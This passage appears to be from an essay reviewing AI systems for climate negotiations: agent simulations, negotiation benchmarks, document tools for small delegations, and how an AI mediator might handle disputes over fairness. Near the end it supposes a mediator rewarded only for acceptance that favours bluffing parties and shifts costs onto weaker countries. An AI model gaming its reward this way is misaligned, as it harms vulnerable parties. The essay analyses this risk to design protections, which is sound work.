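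The paper's title mentions equity, but equity was not one of the goals. The researchers measured it afterwards, using the Gini index of emissions across regions, which runs from 0 (perfect equality) to 1 (greatest inequality). A compromise policy had the lowest average inequality. Policies that put the climate or the economy first were less equal, perhaps because the climate-first policies held back developing regions and the economy-first policies let rich regions emit more. Under an older model with a single goal, inequality rose to about 0.5 by 2100. The compromise policy also let warming reach about 3.5°C by 2300, so it was not a good outcome for vulnerable countries.

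The index reflects a view of fairness. As described, it compares regions' total emissions without adjusting for population, so a region of a billion people and a region of a hundred million would count as equal if they emitted the same total, although emissions per person would be ten times as high in the smaller one. The index also leaves out each region's past emissions.

A more basic limitation is that all 12 agents received the same reward, based on the state of the whole world. No region had any reason to resist a policy that made it poorer, so the model left out the conflict over how to share the burden. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge this and call for explicit equity goals in later versions. Whoever defines those goals would have to choose a principle of equity.

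### Agreements built from small binding deals

International agreements often grow out of many small deals, each of which limits what the parties can agree on later. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (Benac, Ma and colleagues, Harvard, 2026) presents a set of test games based on this process. Each player has a list of possible commitments and can't withdraw one after making it. Players take turns choosing a partner and proposing a bundle of commitments for the two of them. The partner accepts if it expects to end up no worse off. Players receive points only at the end, depending on how far the commitments have advanced the goals they support or oppose.

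The researchers generated most of the games at random but based five on a role-play exercise in which participants represented countries in climate talks. An LLM read the participants' position papers and listed the outcomes that each country wanted or feared. It merged these into a common set of goals, scored each country's support for every goal, and worked out which actions would advance which goals. The resulting games had 22 players and 45 goals. All five came from the same papers, and their lists of actions were very similar (0.96 out of 1). Their lists of goals were less similar (0.79), so the issues that the countries disputed in each game depended partly on the run that produced it.

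The difficult part of these games is judging a deal before the rest of the agreement exists. Suppose an offer combines a project worth 30 points to each side with a concession that takes 25 points from the partner and gives the proposer 10. A partner that looks only at the immediate gain will accept for a net gain of 5 points. But it could have refused, agreed on the project alone in a later round, and gained 30.

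Benac and colleagues compared three ways of judging offers. The first counts only the immediate gain. The second is cautious: the player assumes that everything it wants will happen anyway, so it looks only at the harm a deal could do. The third is defensive: the player assumes that others will bring about some of the outcomes it fears regardless, so it concentrates on securing benefits. The table shows the players' total gain or loss in points compared with not negotiating. Its first three rows are random games in which the players' interests often clashed.

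| Type of game | Immediate gain | Cautious | Defensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits and harms balanced | +14 | −14 | −34 |
| Mostly harms, with trap offers like the one above | −13 | +12 | −197 |
| Mostly benefits | +47 | −261 | +54 |
| Climate role-play | +19 | −83 | +27 |

No method won in every type of game. The defensive method did best in the climate games, but its lead over the immediate-gain method was within the margin of error. Two systems trained by reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method used in RICE-N, did worse in balanced games than players who never negotiated, losing about 45 points.

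An adviser that worked well in one kind of negotiation could therefore do damage in another. But the games leave out much of what makes climate talks hard. Every player knows exactly what the others want, and two players can make a deal that harms a third, who cannot veto it. The scores add together all the players' results, so a method can rate well even if some countries lose.

### A simulated deal among six blocs

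In *Escaping the Multipolar Trap in Global Climate Negotiations*, Thiessen, Bunzl and Beaumont (2026) tested Smartsettle Infinity, a platform that is closer to a mediator. Thiessen, the lead author, invented the software, and Bunzl co-founded a campaign for governments to adopt policies simultaneously, which their report recommends. The test was therefore not independent, though this does not make its results wrong.

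The simulation grouped the world's countries into six blocs: the Global North, China and Russia, emerging high emitters, the Global South, small island states and the least developed countries. AI agents played the blocs under the researchers' supervision, with preferences drawn from public positions and economic data. Each agent confidentially submitted to the platform the values it placed on different emission cuts, funding sources, penalties and other terms. After three rounds of confidential bidding, the blocs had a provisional agreement. The software then searched for a package that made the smallest gain for any bloc as large as possible. If one package improved three parties' positions by 10, 10 and 2, and another by 5, 5 and 5, it would choose the second.

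All six blocs gained from the final package. Their combined gain was almost $1 trillion a year, about 30% more than under the provisional agreement. The package cut emissions by 6.4 billion tonnes a year, or about 12% of the world total. A tax on currency trading paid for much of a global climate fund. Without the fund, the software found no deal that the Global South would accept.

The 30% gain is less impressive than it looks because the researchers deliberately stopped the bidding early, which left room for improvement. The tax also made the deal easier by raising money from currency traders, who were not part of the negotiation. The agents had no reason to exaggerate because people outside the dispute had set their preferences. A finance ministry would have a reason to exaggerate, even if it were promised that the software would keep its information secret.

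The rule for choosing a package is based on one idea of fairness, protecting whoever gains least. But it measures gains relative to the provisional agreement, so a bloc that did badly in that agreement may stay behind. Thiessen and colleagues say they tested whether a deal was structurally possible, not whether governments would accept it. Their simulation supports the narrower claim that a deal was structurally possible, given the preferences they chose.

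### Simulated negotiators and real ones

LLM agents seem more promising as stand-ins for diplomats because they can read a brief and argue in words. *Diversity Without Fidelity* (Andric, 2026) tested whether their negotiations produce a plausible range of outcomes. Five agents bargained over a regulation for up to 15 turns, and an authority would decide anything they left unresolved. One scenario dealt with financial trading and another with emergency electricity cuts.

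In the standard set-up, 314 of 315 negotiations ended without agreement. By comparison, when US agencies bring affected groups together to negotiate a regulation, they reach full consensus in roughly a third of cases. Switching on the models' reasoning mode changed the style of the talks but not the results. In the electricity scenario, agents running on DeepSeek V3.2 softened their positions in 93% of runs, and no two of the 15 runs followed the same path, but all 15 ended without agreement. Checking only whether the agents' behavior varied would have missed this problem.

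Agreement was possible under these rules, since simple programs without a language model that conceded more as the deadline approached agreed in 14 of 15 runs. The LLM agents also agreed in 141 of 180 runs when they kept private notes on each side's concessions and the open issues. But almost all of those agreements were compromises, which Andric considers another unrealistic pattern. If a small change in the instructions can move a simulation from constant failure to frequent agreement, a researcher who uses it to compare consensus with majority voting might mostly be measuring the effect of the instructions.

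Describing an agent's role can also change the result. Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026), in *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, had four agents play an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen in 53 environmental scenarios. In 12 of these, the scoring favoured pollution. In one, a trade embargo had made clean production impossible and polluting production seven times as profitable as usual. The researchers measured how often the agents reached an equilibrium, where none could gain by changing only its own choice.

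Agents given descriptions of their roles and motives almost never reached the polluting equilibrium, even when they also had a full table of points. With the table but no descriptions, one Qwen model reached it in 65% of runs, a larger Qwen model reached it in 90%, and the other two models never did.

In the 41 scenarios where the points favoured a green outcome, the larger Qwen model without role descriptions reached equilibrium in 96% of runs when it could not see the table of points, but in only 17% when it could. The table should have helped if the model was simply following the points, so removing the role descriptions does not seem to have revealed how the agents respond to incentives. These were fairly small models making a single choice, and newer ones may do better, but the study gives good reason to test several role descriptions before trusting a simulated country.

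### Principles treated as preferences

None of these experiments represents a disagreement about what is fair. Biswas and colleagues gave all the regions the same goals. The Harvard games and the Smartsettle simulation turned whatever each party cared about into points, so a country that believes polluters should pay would simply have a high score for that outcome.

In the three-country example, South pays 10 whether the countries divide the cost by past emissions or by income, so an agent that cares only about its own bill has no preference between the two rules. But a government in South that believed in historical responsibility would object to the income rule, because North would pay 50 instead of 60 and Middle would pay the difference.

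A modeller could subtract 3 points from South's score whenever the division ignored past emissions. The agent would then accept the income rule in return for a payment of 4, but a government that believed past emissions should count might refuse. Because the penalty doesn't include the reasons for that belief, the agent also could not identify when its own argument applied to itself, or revise its position in response to a better one.

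The role descriptions come closest to representing values, because agents sometimes followed them instead of pursuing points. But a role such as "activist" does not specify how to divide costs. Manoranjan and Gaikwad suggest that where values conflict, models of deliberation may work better than models that treat parties as point maximisers. A more useful test would give LLM agents opposing equity principles and check whether they applied them consistently, even when doing so cost them money.

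### Reading tools for small delegations

The AI tools that delegates use have more modest aims. Most are advisory and help a delegation cope with the volume of documents and meetings. Official documents at the yearly climate conference grew by 27% between 2015 and 2024, according to UN Today. Many meetings also run at the same time, and observers counted at least 17 at one point during the 2014 conference.

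*Procedural justice and (in)equitable participation in climate negotiations* (Klöck, Baatz and Wendler, 2025) gives a rough estimate that a country needs at least 15 delegates to take part fully. With that many, it could cover the relevant meetings and some side events, talk to journalists and campaigners, and give its delegates some rest. In an earlier survey, most negotiators from small island states asked for ten delegates or fewer, but other researchers saw delegations of about 17 struggling to keep up.

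Between 2015 and 2023, the average delegation had 61 members, but 31 countries averaged fewer than 15. The shortage has eased, with only 16 countries sending fewer than 15 people to COP28 in 2023, compared with around 70 at some earlier conferences. These counts also overstate some countries' negotiating capacity, because the official lists can include security staff and business representatives who don't negotiate.

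Germany presented NegotiateCOP, a tool for small delegations, at COP30 in 2025. It uses LLMs to search thousands of documents that countries have submitted to the UN talks, according to *Small delegations, big impact*, an article from the German development ministry (BMZ). It can compare countries' positions, identify their "red lines" and answer questions. The tool grew out of work on the plastics treaty talks, for which the German development agency GIZ offers a similar application. Delgado (2025), in *Use of artificial intelligence both praised and criticized at COP30 climate talks*, reported that NegotiateCOP was still a prototype and that its designer hoped it would help countries such as El Salvador and Ivory Coast.

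AGNES's *ClimateAction-AI*, an assistant for African negotiators, suggests negotiating moves and short statements to make in the room, and shows sources from its library where they support an answer. Brazil's COP30 presidency offered a chatbot in more than 50 languages that could help delegations follow texts and find precedents, according to COP30's *Meet Macaozinho, an AI chatbot specialising in global climate change*. A year earlier, a tool called Polly helped young negotiators from 14 countries, most of whom did not speak English as their first language, according to *Supporting Youth Negotiators at COPs* by GainForest, which developed the tool.

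Evidence that such tools help is still weak. In July 2025, negotiators from nine African countries used an AI system in Bonn to set priorities and look for common ground. The World Economic Forum's *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations* reports that 91% of participants found insights they would otherwise have missed, and that coordination took 60% less time. But these figures come from feedback after the sessions, and the article was written by the people who run ComplexChaos, the start-up that co-led the trial. The article gives neither the number of participants nor a comparison with people who prepared without AI. More independent evidence may come from Yi hyun Kang, who interviewed 17 delegates, developers and others at the June 2026 talks in Bonn, according to AIA NRW's *AI Use in International Climate Negotiations*.

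Even very good software for analysing published submissions would solve only part of the problem, because it can't cover meetings that a delegation doesn't attend. Klöck and colleagues point out that small delegations struggle most with informal meetings, which chairs often schedule at short notice. The closed talks in Antalya caused similar complaints.

### Dependence on a few suppliers

UN Today warns that a small group of companies and research institutions, mostly in the Global North, dominates AI development. Their systems may overlook perspectives from poorer countries, and small delegations have the least capacity to check the answers. This is a concern for any tool that summarises other countries' positions. GPT-4o, for example, often identified different principles in climate speeches than van Santen did. A large delegation could have a specialist read the original speech, but a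 delegation of five might base its strategy on a mistaken summary.

Confidentiality may matter even more. A negotiator who asks an AI system how to defend a fallback position discloses that position. ComplexChaos uses OpenAI's models, so African governments that adopted its system would depend on at least two American companies. BMZ says that NegotiateCOP runs on a server in Germany and stores no personal information or requests. This partly addresses the concern about companies, but Germany is a party to the climate talks and has an interest in who pays. The Netherlands was in a similar position with the Triptych spreadsheets. NegotiateCOP is free and needs no registration, which makes it attractive to the countries that can least afford an alternative.

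## Designing a mediator for parties who disagree about fairness

Tools such as NegotiateCOP help one delegation at a time. An AI mediator would have to help North, Middle and South together, although they share no principle of fairness that it could apply. Philosophers and lawyers have proposed several ways for people who disagree about fairness to reach agreement, and AI researchers have begun to draw on these proposals.

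### Agreeing for different reasons

In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls (1987) asked how a society can remain stable when its members hold incompatible religious and moral views. He answered that they can all endorse the same principles of justice, each for their own reasons. One citizen might support religious freedom because she thinks faith is worthless unless it is voluntary, and another because he distrusts governments that judge doctrine. Rawls contrasted this overlapping consensus with a modus vivendi, which the parties keep only while it serves their interests. A treaty between rival states is an example, since either state may break it once strong enough to do better.

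Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, doubts that people who disagree deeply will converge on abstract principles, but observes that they often agree on what to do in a particular case. For example, some people may want to protect an endangered species out of duty to nature, others because an ecosystem depends on it, and others because it might yield a medicine. Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement.

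Sunstein's main example is the seven-member commission that wrote sentencing guidelines for US federal courts in the 1980s. Its members disagreed about how to rank crimes by seriousness, and they had no evidence on how small changes in punishment affect crime. They based the guidelines mainly on average past sentences and gave specific reasons for departing from them. This resembles grandfathering, because existing practice became the starting point. Sunstein accepts the risk that the commission carried old prejudices into the new rules.

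People can also agree on a principle and leave its application open. Legislators who can't settle how strict a rule should be may require what is "feasible" or "reasonable" and leave officials to work out what that means. The climate convention's "common but differentiated responsibilities" looks like an agreement of this kind. An AI mediator that turned the phrase into percentages would, like those officials, be making much of the real decision.

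The international lawyer Thomas Franck treated fairness itself as something parties negotiate. *Need For Fairness In Climate Change Negotiations* (Mohanty, 2025) summarises his account, in which success means "an agreed formula located at a conceptual intersection between various plausible formulas". The equal blend of three rules, under which North pays 46.7, Middle 40 and South 13.3, would qualify if the countries agreed to it. Franck set two limits. No party may place its own idea of fairness above negotiation, and an inequality is acceptable only if it benefits those at the bottom proportionally at least as much as everyone else.

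Mohanty rejects the first limit. He belongs to a school of legal scholarship that studies how colonialism shaped international law, and he argues that negotiations which ignore history are likely to reproduce its injustices. Treating past emissions as one claim among several already concedes something to North. But if South can declare its principle non-negotiable, so can North, and they will have little left to negotiate. South might do better to ask for a guaranteed minimum weight for past emissions, which would recognise history and leave everything above that minimum open to negotiation.

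### From AI alignment to mediation

AI researchers met the same problem when they asked whose values AI systems should follow. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argued that designers should look for principles that people with different beliefs can accept as fair, instead of identifying the true moral theory. Even a designer who had found the true theory could not convince everyone of it, and would end up imposing it. Gabriel thought human rights were a promising basis because African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions all offer reasons to support them. He was more doubtful about codes of AI ethics. A review of 84 of them found that they converged on five principles, including justice and fairness, but differed on what the principles meant and how to apply them.

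Gabriel also considered Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing their own position. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) tried this with 2,508 people in five studies. Participants behind the veil more often chose principles for AI that put the worst-off first, and more often endorsed them on reflection. This is useful evidence of what people consider fair when they don't know how a rule will affect them, but North's delegates know whom they represent.

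*A Matter of Principle?* (Gabriel and Keeling, 2025) argues that the common goals of following human intentions, or of being helpful, honest and harmless, give an AI system too little guidance when several parties are involved and offer no justification to the people it affects. The paper argues that AI systems should instead follow principles that emerge from a fair process. The common goals are inadequate for a mediator because, once the total cost is fixed, helping North pay less means making Middle or South pay more.

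Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue in *Societal and technological progress* that much of this research assumes rational people would agree on a single ethics if they could talk for long enough under ideal conditions. They dispute this assumption. They expect moral disagreement to last, and they credit courts, legislatures, negotiation and habits of compromise with keeping it peaceful. They would give AI systems more information about their setting, let communities shape the norms of the systems they use, keep adjusting those norms, and divide authority over them among several bodies.

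Three decades of climate talks have not produced a shared principle, which fits this view better than it fits the hope of convergence. But the proposal helps less when the dispute is between communities. If one system adapted to North's norms and another to South's, the two systems would reproduce the disagreement, so the countries would still need common rules for the mediation.

Parties who disagree about fairness can't rely on a model's training to supply the mediator's rules. *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov, 2025) examines three ways of giving AI systems values: collecting moral judgments from a crowd, training on people's ratings of answers, and training on a written set of principles. It concludes that none of these gives an AI system's controversial judgments enough justification or political legitimacy where reasonable people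 disagree. A mediator's authority would therefore have to come largely from the parties' consent to how it works.

### What the parties have to settle first

Someone has to draw up the menu of principles. Baum and Steingrüber (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, frame the general question of who should decide as a choice between the people affected and experts on ethics. Experts could keep out a principle like the equal charge that cut North's bill by more than half, but nobody elected them and they disagree among themselves. The countries have the authority to choose, but each has a reason to add principles that favor it.

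The two groups can also work together. Tessler and colleagues describe how the United States changed its rules for allocating donated kidneys. The old system considered how long patients had waited and how many years of life they could expect to gain, and critics said it discriminated against older people. After public consultations with patients and experts, a new formula weighed ten variables, and both doctors and patient groups praised it. But the process took 20 years, and no patient had a veto.

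Even when countries agree on a menu of principles, the mediator has a good deal of freedom in applying them. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, points out that general principles rarely determine what to do in a concrete case, so many important choices become visible only in what a model writes once people are using it. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares the people who rate answers for AI training to judges, and argues that these raters have too much discretion and too little scrutiny. Since "responsibility" can refer to past or current emissions, the countries should settle start dates, gases and data when they agree on the principles.

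Confidentiality lets delegates admit things that would cause trouble at home. Tessler and colleagues add that people may speak more frankly without social pressure from the group, but they warn that parties who never meet may not develop the trust and empathy that help an agreement last. Private sessions also make it hard to check whether the mediator has told everyone the same thing. A sensible design would keep each party's priorities and fallback positions secret but show everyone the data and calculations. Brandstedt and Brülde count accuracy and transparency among the norms of a fair negotiation, whichever theory of fair shares is correct.

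The countries must also decide whether the mediator may propose terms or should only help them talk. A proposal can bring the model's own standard of fairness into the talks, and a tired delegation may accept it because it has already been proposed. But Brandstedt and Brülde argue that differences in money, staff and expertise shift the outcome in favour of the richer countries, and a mediator that only facilitates will do little to correct this. The charity experiment also showed that facilitation isn't neutral.

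As a compromise, the mediator could offer several proposals and state the principle behind each. Tessler and colleagues suggest that a human mediator could edit the AI's drafts before anyone else sees them. They also suggest showing participants how the system expects them to rank the options, so that they can correct its predictions. These corrections would matter most to delegates who don't write in standard English, because language models may predict their preferences less accurately.

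The final text should let parties record their dissent. North might agree to pay 46.7 while stating that it does not accept liability for past emissions. Sunstein sees a great advantage in leaving theory out of an agreement, because the losers "lose a decision, but not the world" and can argue their principle again elsewhere. But a reservation could weaken the promise it accompanies, so the mediator should record the objection next to the amount and confirm that the amount is still due.

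That record would be useful when the countries review the terms. Berg (2019), in *Incomplete Ideal Theory*, argues that incompletely theorized agreements let a society keep making progress even though its members disagree about the ideal. Regular reviews also keep a rule from becoming as outdated as the Annex I list. But each review reopens the bargaining, and a country that expects one soon may delay its spending, hoping for better terms. The countries could update the data every year and reconsider the weights only once a decade. Middle's share would then rise automatically as it grew richer, without a new argument over how much income should count.

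A country also needs a way to stop the process if it finds that the mediator is biased or has been hacked. But if any country can dismiss the mediator at will, a stubborn one can threaten to do so whenever it dislikes a proposal. It seems safer to let any country pause the process for a technical inspection but require at least two to replace the system. Each country could still leave the talks or refuse the result. The supplier should not be able to change the model during the talks without everyone's consent, since different models favour different countries. Tessler and colleagues leave open who should train and run such a system.

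Finally, the parties and the developer need a measure of success. Brandstedt and Brülde answer the worry that a fair procedure could end in disaster by fixing the common goal first, so that the parties negotiate only how to divide the burden. On that view, a deal in which the three countries promise 70 of the 100 they need is a failure, even if all three accept it. Whether countries keep their promises and whether the poorest end up better off would be better measures than a signature, but that evidence takes years to arrive. Acceptance is the obvious thing to train a system on because it is known the same day.

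### A mediation among North, Middle and South

Suppose that the three countries tell the mediator in confidence the most they will pay towards the cost of 100.

| | North | Middle | South | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most that each says it will pay | 40 | 42 | 20 | 102 |
| Best deal for South within those limits | 40 | 42 | 18 | 100 |
| Equal blend of the three rules | 46.7 | 40 | 13.3 | 100 |

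The parties' stated limits add up to 102, 2 more than needed, so a deal is possible. But North and Middle will pay no more than 82 between them, so South must pay at least 18. That is close to the highest share any of the three rules would give it (20) and nearly twice the lowest (10). If the mediator divided the spare 2 equally among the three parties, South would pay 19.3.

Suppose North was bluffing and would really pay up to 50. The equal blend is then within every country's limit. Compared with the blend, the bluff saves North 6.7 and costs Middle an extra 2 and South an extra 4.7.

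Suppose the mediator thinks there is a 95% chance that North is bluffing. If it takes the other two countries at their word and proposes the equal blend, it can expect agreement 95% of the time. If it proposes 40, 42 and 18, it can expect agreement every time. A system rewarded for acceptance will choose the second proposal as long as it has any doubt that North is bluffing.

Middle and South will eventually notice that holding firm works to their advantage. If Middle then says 38 and South 12, the three stated limits add up to only 90. The mediator will report that no deal is possible, even though the countries would together pay up to 112.

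Honesty alone would not make the result fair. South may have offered as much as 20 because floods and droughts would hurt it most if the programme failed. In that case, a mediator that works only from limits will charge South more because it is vulnerable, not because it is wealthy.

These conclusions follow from the arithmetic and the assumption that acceptance is the only reward. Nobody seems to have tested whether a language model trained this way would favour the party that holds out. The risk is realistic enough to plan for, because training on endorsement is already an established method, as the Habermas Machine showed.

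### Protecting the parties that give way

A fairness floor limits how badly any party can do. The countries might agree at the start that South will never pay more than 15. North and Middle would then have to find 85. They have offered only 82, so the mediator would report a gap of 3 instead of passing it on to South. If North is bluffing, it now has a reason to offer more. If it isn't, the talks fail, and South loses a deal it was willing to pay 18 for. Letting South waive its protection would not help much, because the others could wait for it to do so.

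How high to set the floor is itself a question of fairness. Franck's second limit and the results of Weidinger and colleagues both support protecting the worst-off, but neither gives a specific level.

Protection costs less if the mediator can also find savings. At the lower cost of 80 in the original example, the equal blend comes to 37.3, 32 and 10.7, all within the limits the countries have already stated. North would then have no honest reason to lower its limit, since the programme is worth as much to it as before.

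Another protection is to make countries give reasons. Brandstedt and Brülde propose a "reasons condition", under which a claim counts only if its most plausible version rests on a reasonable moral principle. Negotiators could then set aside claims that express only self-interest. North could meet this condition if it had to defend only its own figure of 40, which is what it would pay if income and current emissions counted equally. But under the same weighting, Middle would pay 45 and South 15, and Middle has refused to pay more than 42.

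The test is much harder to pass when it applies to the whole division. No weighting of the three rules keeps all three countries within their stated limits, because any weighting that charges North 40 or less charges Middle at least 43.3. A mediator required to publish the basis of each proposal would therefore have to admit that the split of 40, 42 and 18 reflects what the countries refused to pay. South could show that explanation to its own public and to other governments.

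The explanation would also reveal roughly what North had said in confidence, so the countries would have to agree to publication before stating their limits. Publishing an explanation is also in tension with Sunstein's approach, which works by sparing people from defending their deepest beliefs. The mediator could respect this by explaining how it reached the figures without asking each country to justify its philosophy. Brandstedt and Brülde acknowledge that principled claims can be hard to tell from self-interested ones, as with some arguments for grandfathering.

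The mediator could also check the stated limits against budget laws, parliamentary votes or past payments for similar programmes, although these records can't show what a cabinet would secretly accept. Tessler and colleagues call for research on detecting insincere answers, but a system that judged sincerity from a delegate's wording could easily mistake an unfamiliar style for a lie.

It may be more practical to make bluffing useless. The countries could agree that the mediator will make a single proposal, based on the principles they have accepted, and will not revise it if a country refuses. If North's true limit is 50, it is better off paying 46.7 than having no deal. This works only if North believes there will be no second proposal, and governments that meet every year can't easily promise that.

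Publishing the basis of each proposal seems to be the easiest protection to set up, because the mediator doesn't need to know any country's true limit and the countries don't need to agree on a floor. But it would do little to sway a government that doesn't mind looking stubborn.

### Disputes that belong elsewhere

All these protections assume that the parties should be looking for terms they can both accept, and in some disputes they shouldn't. Leibo and colleagues mention the desegregation of American schools after the Supreme Court's decision in *Brown v. Board of Education*, which the federal government enforced against people who rejected it. A mediator looking for terms that segregationists would accept might well have proposed keeping some schools segregated, which would have been unjust even if both sides had agreed.

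Sunstein makes a similar exception to his own approach. He thinks it right to challenge people's deepest commitments if those commitments deny the basic dignity of others or rest on clear errors of fact or logic, or if the problem can't be resolved any other way. He also notes that the women's movement and other social movements appealed openly to large principles rather than looking for a narrow result that their opponents would accept.

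Mohanty extends the criticism to the climate talks, arguing that they systematically disadvantage poorer countries. He sees a role for international and domestic courts in developing principles of fairness. On this view, South should put its effort into lawsuits, votes and political campaigns, because the shares agreed in mediation will only reflect North's bargaining power. The worked example partly supports this argument, since South paid more when North held out.

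But no court can order North to pay 46.7, and the climate convention has no agreed voting rule. If South refuses mediation, the immediate alternative may be further delay, which probably harms South more than North. South can also combine mediation with other methods. The International Court of Justice's advisory opinion gives it a legal argument that past emissions and capability must both count, and the countries could write that into the mediator's instructions. A campaign that makes refusal unpopular in North could raise the amount North is willing to pay.

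This reply is convincing only if mediation leaves the other routes open. South should not have to give up its right to sue or campaign in order to take part. The mediator must also be free to end the process by reporting that a dispute belongs in court or in politics, and rewarding it only for acceptance would not encourage this. Where one side denies the other's basic rights and an effective court is available, the case against mediation is stronger than the reply. Dividing climate costs is different because a court can find that North has a duty to contribute even if it cannot set the amount.
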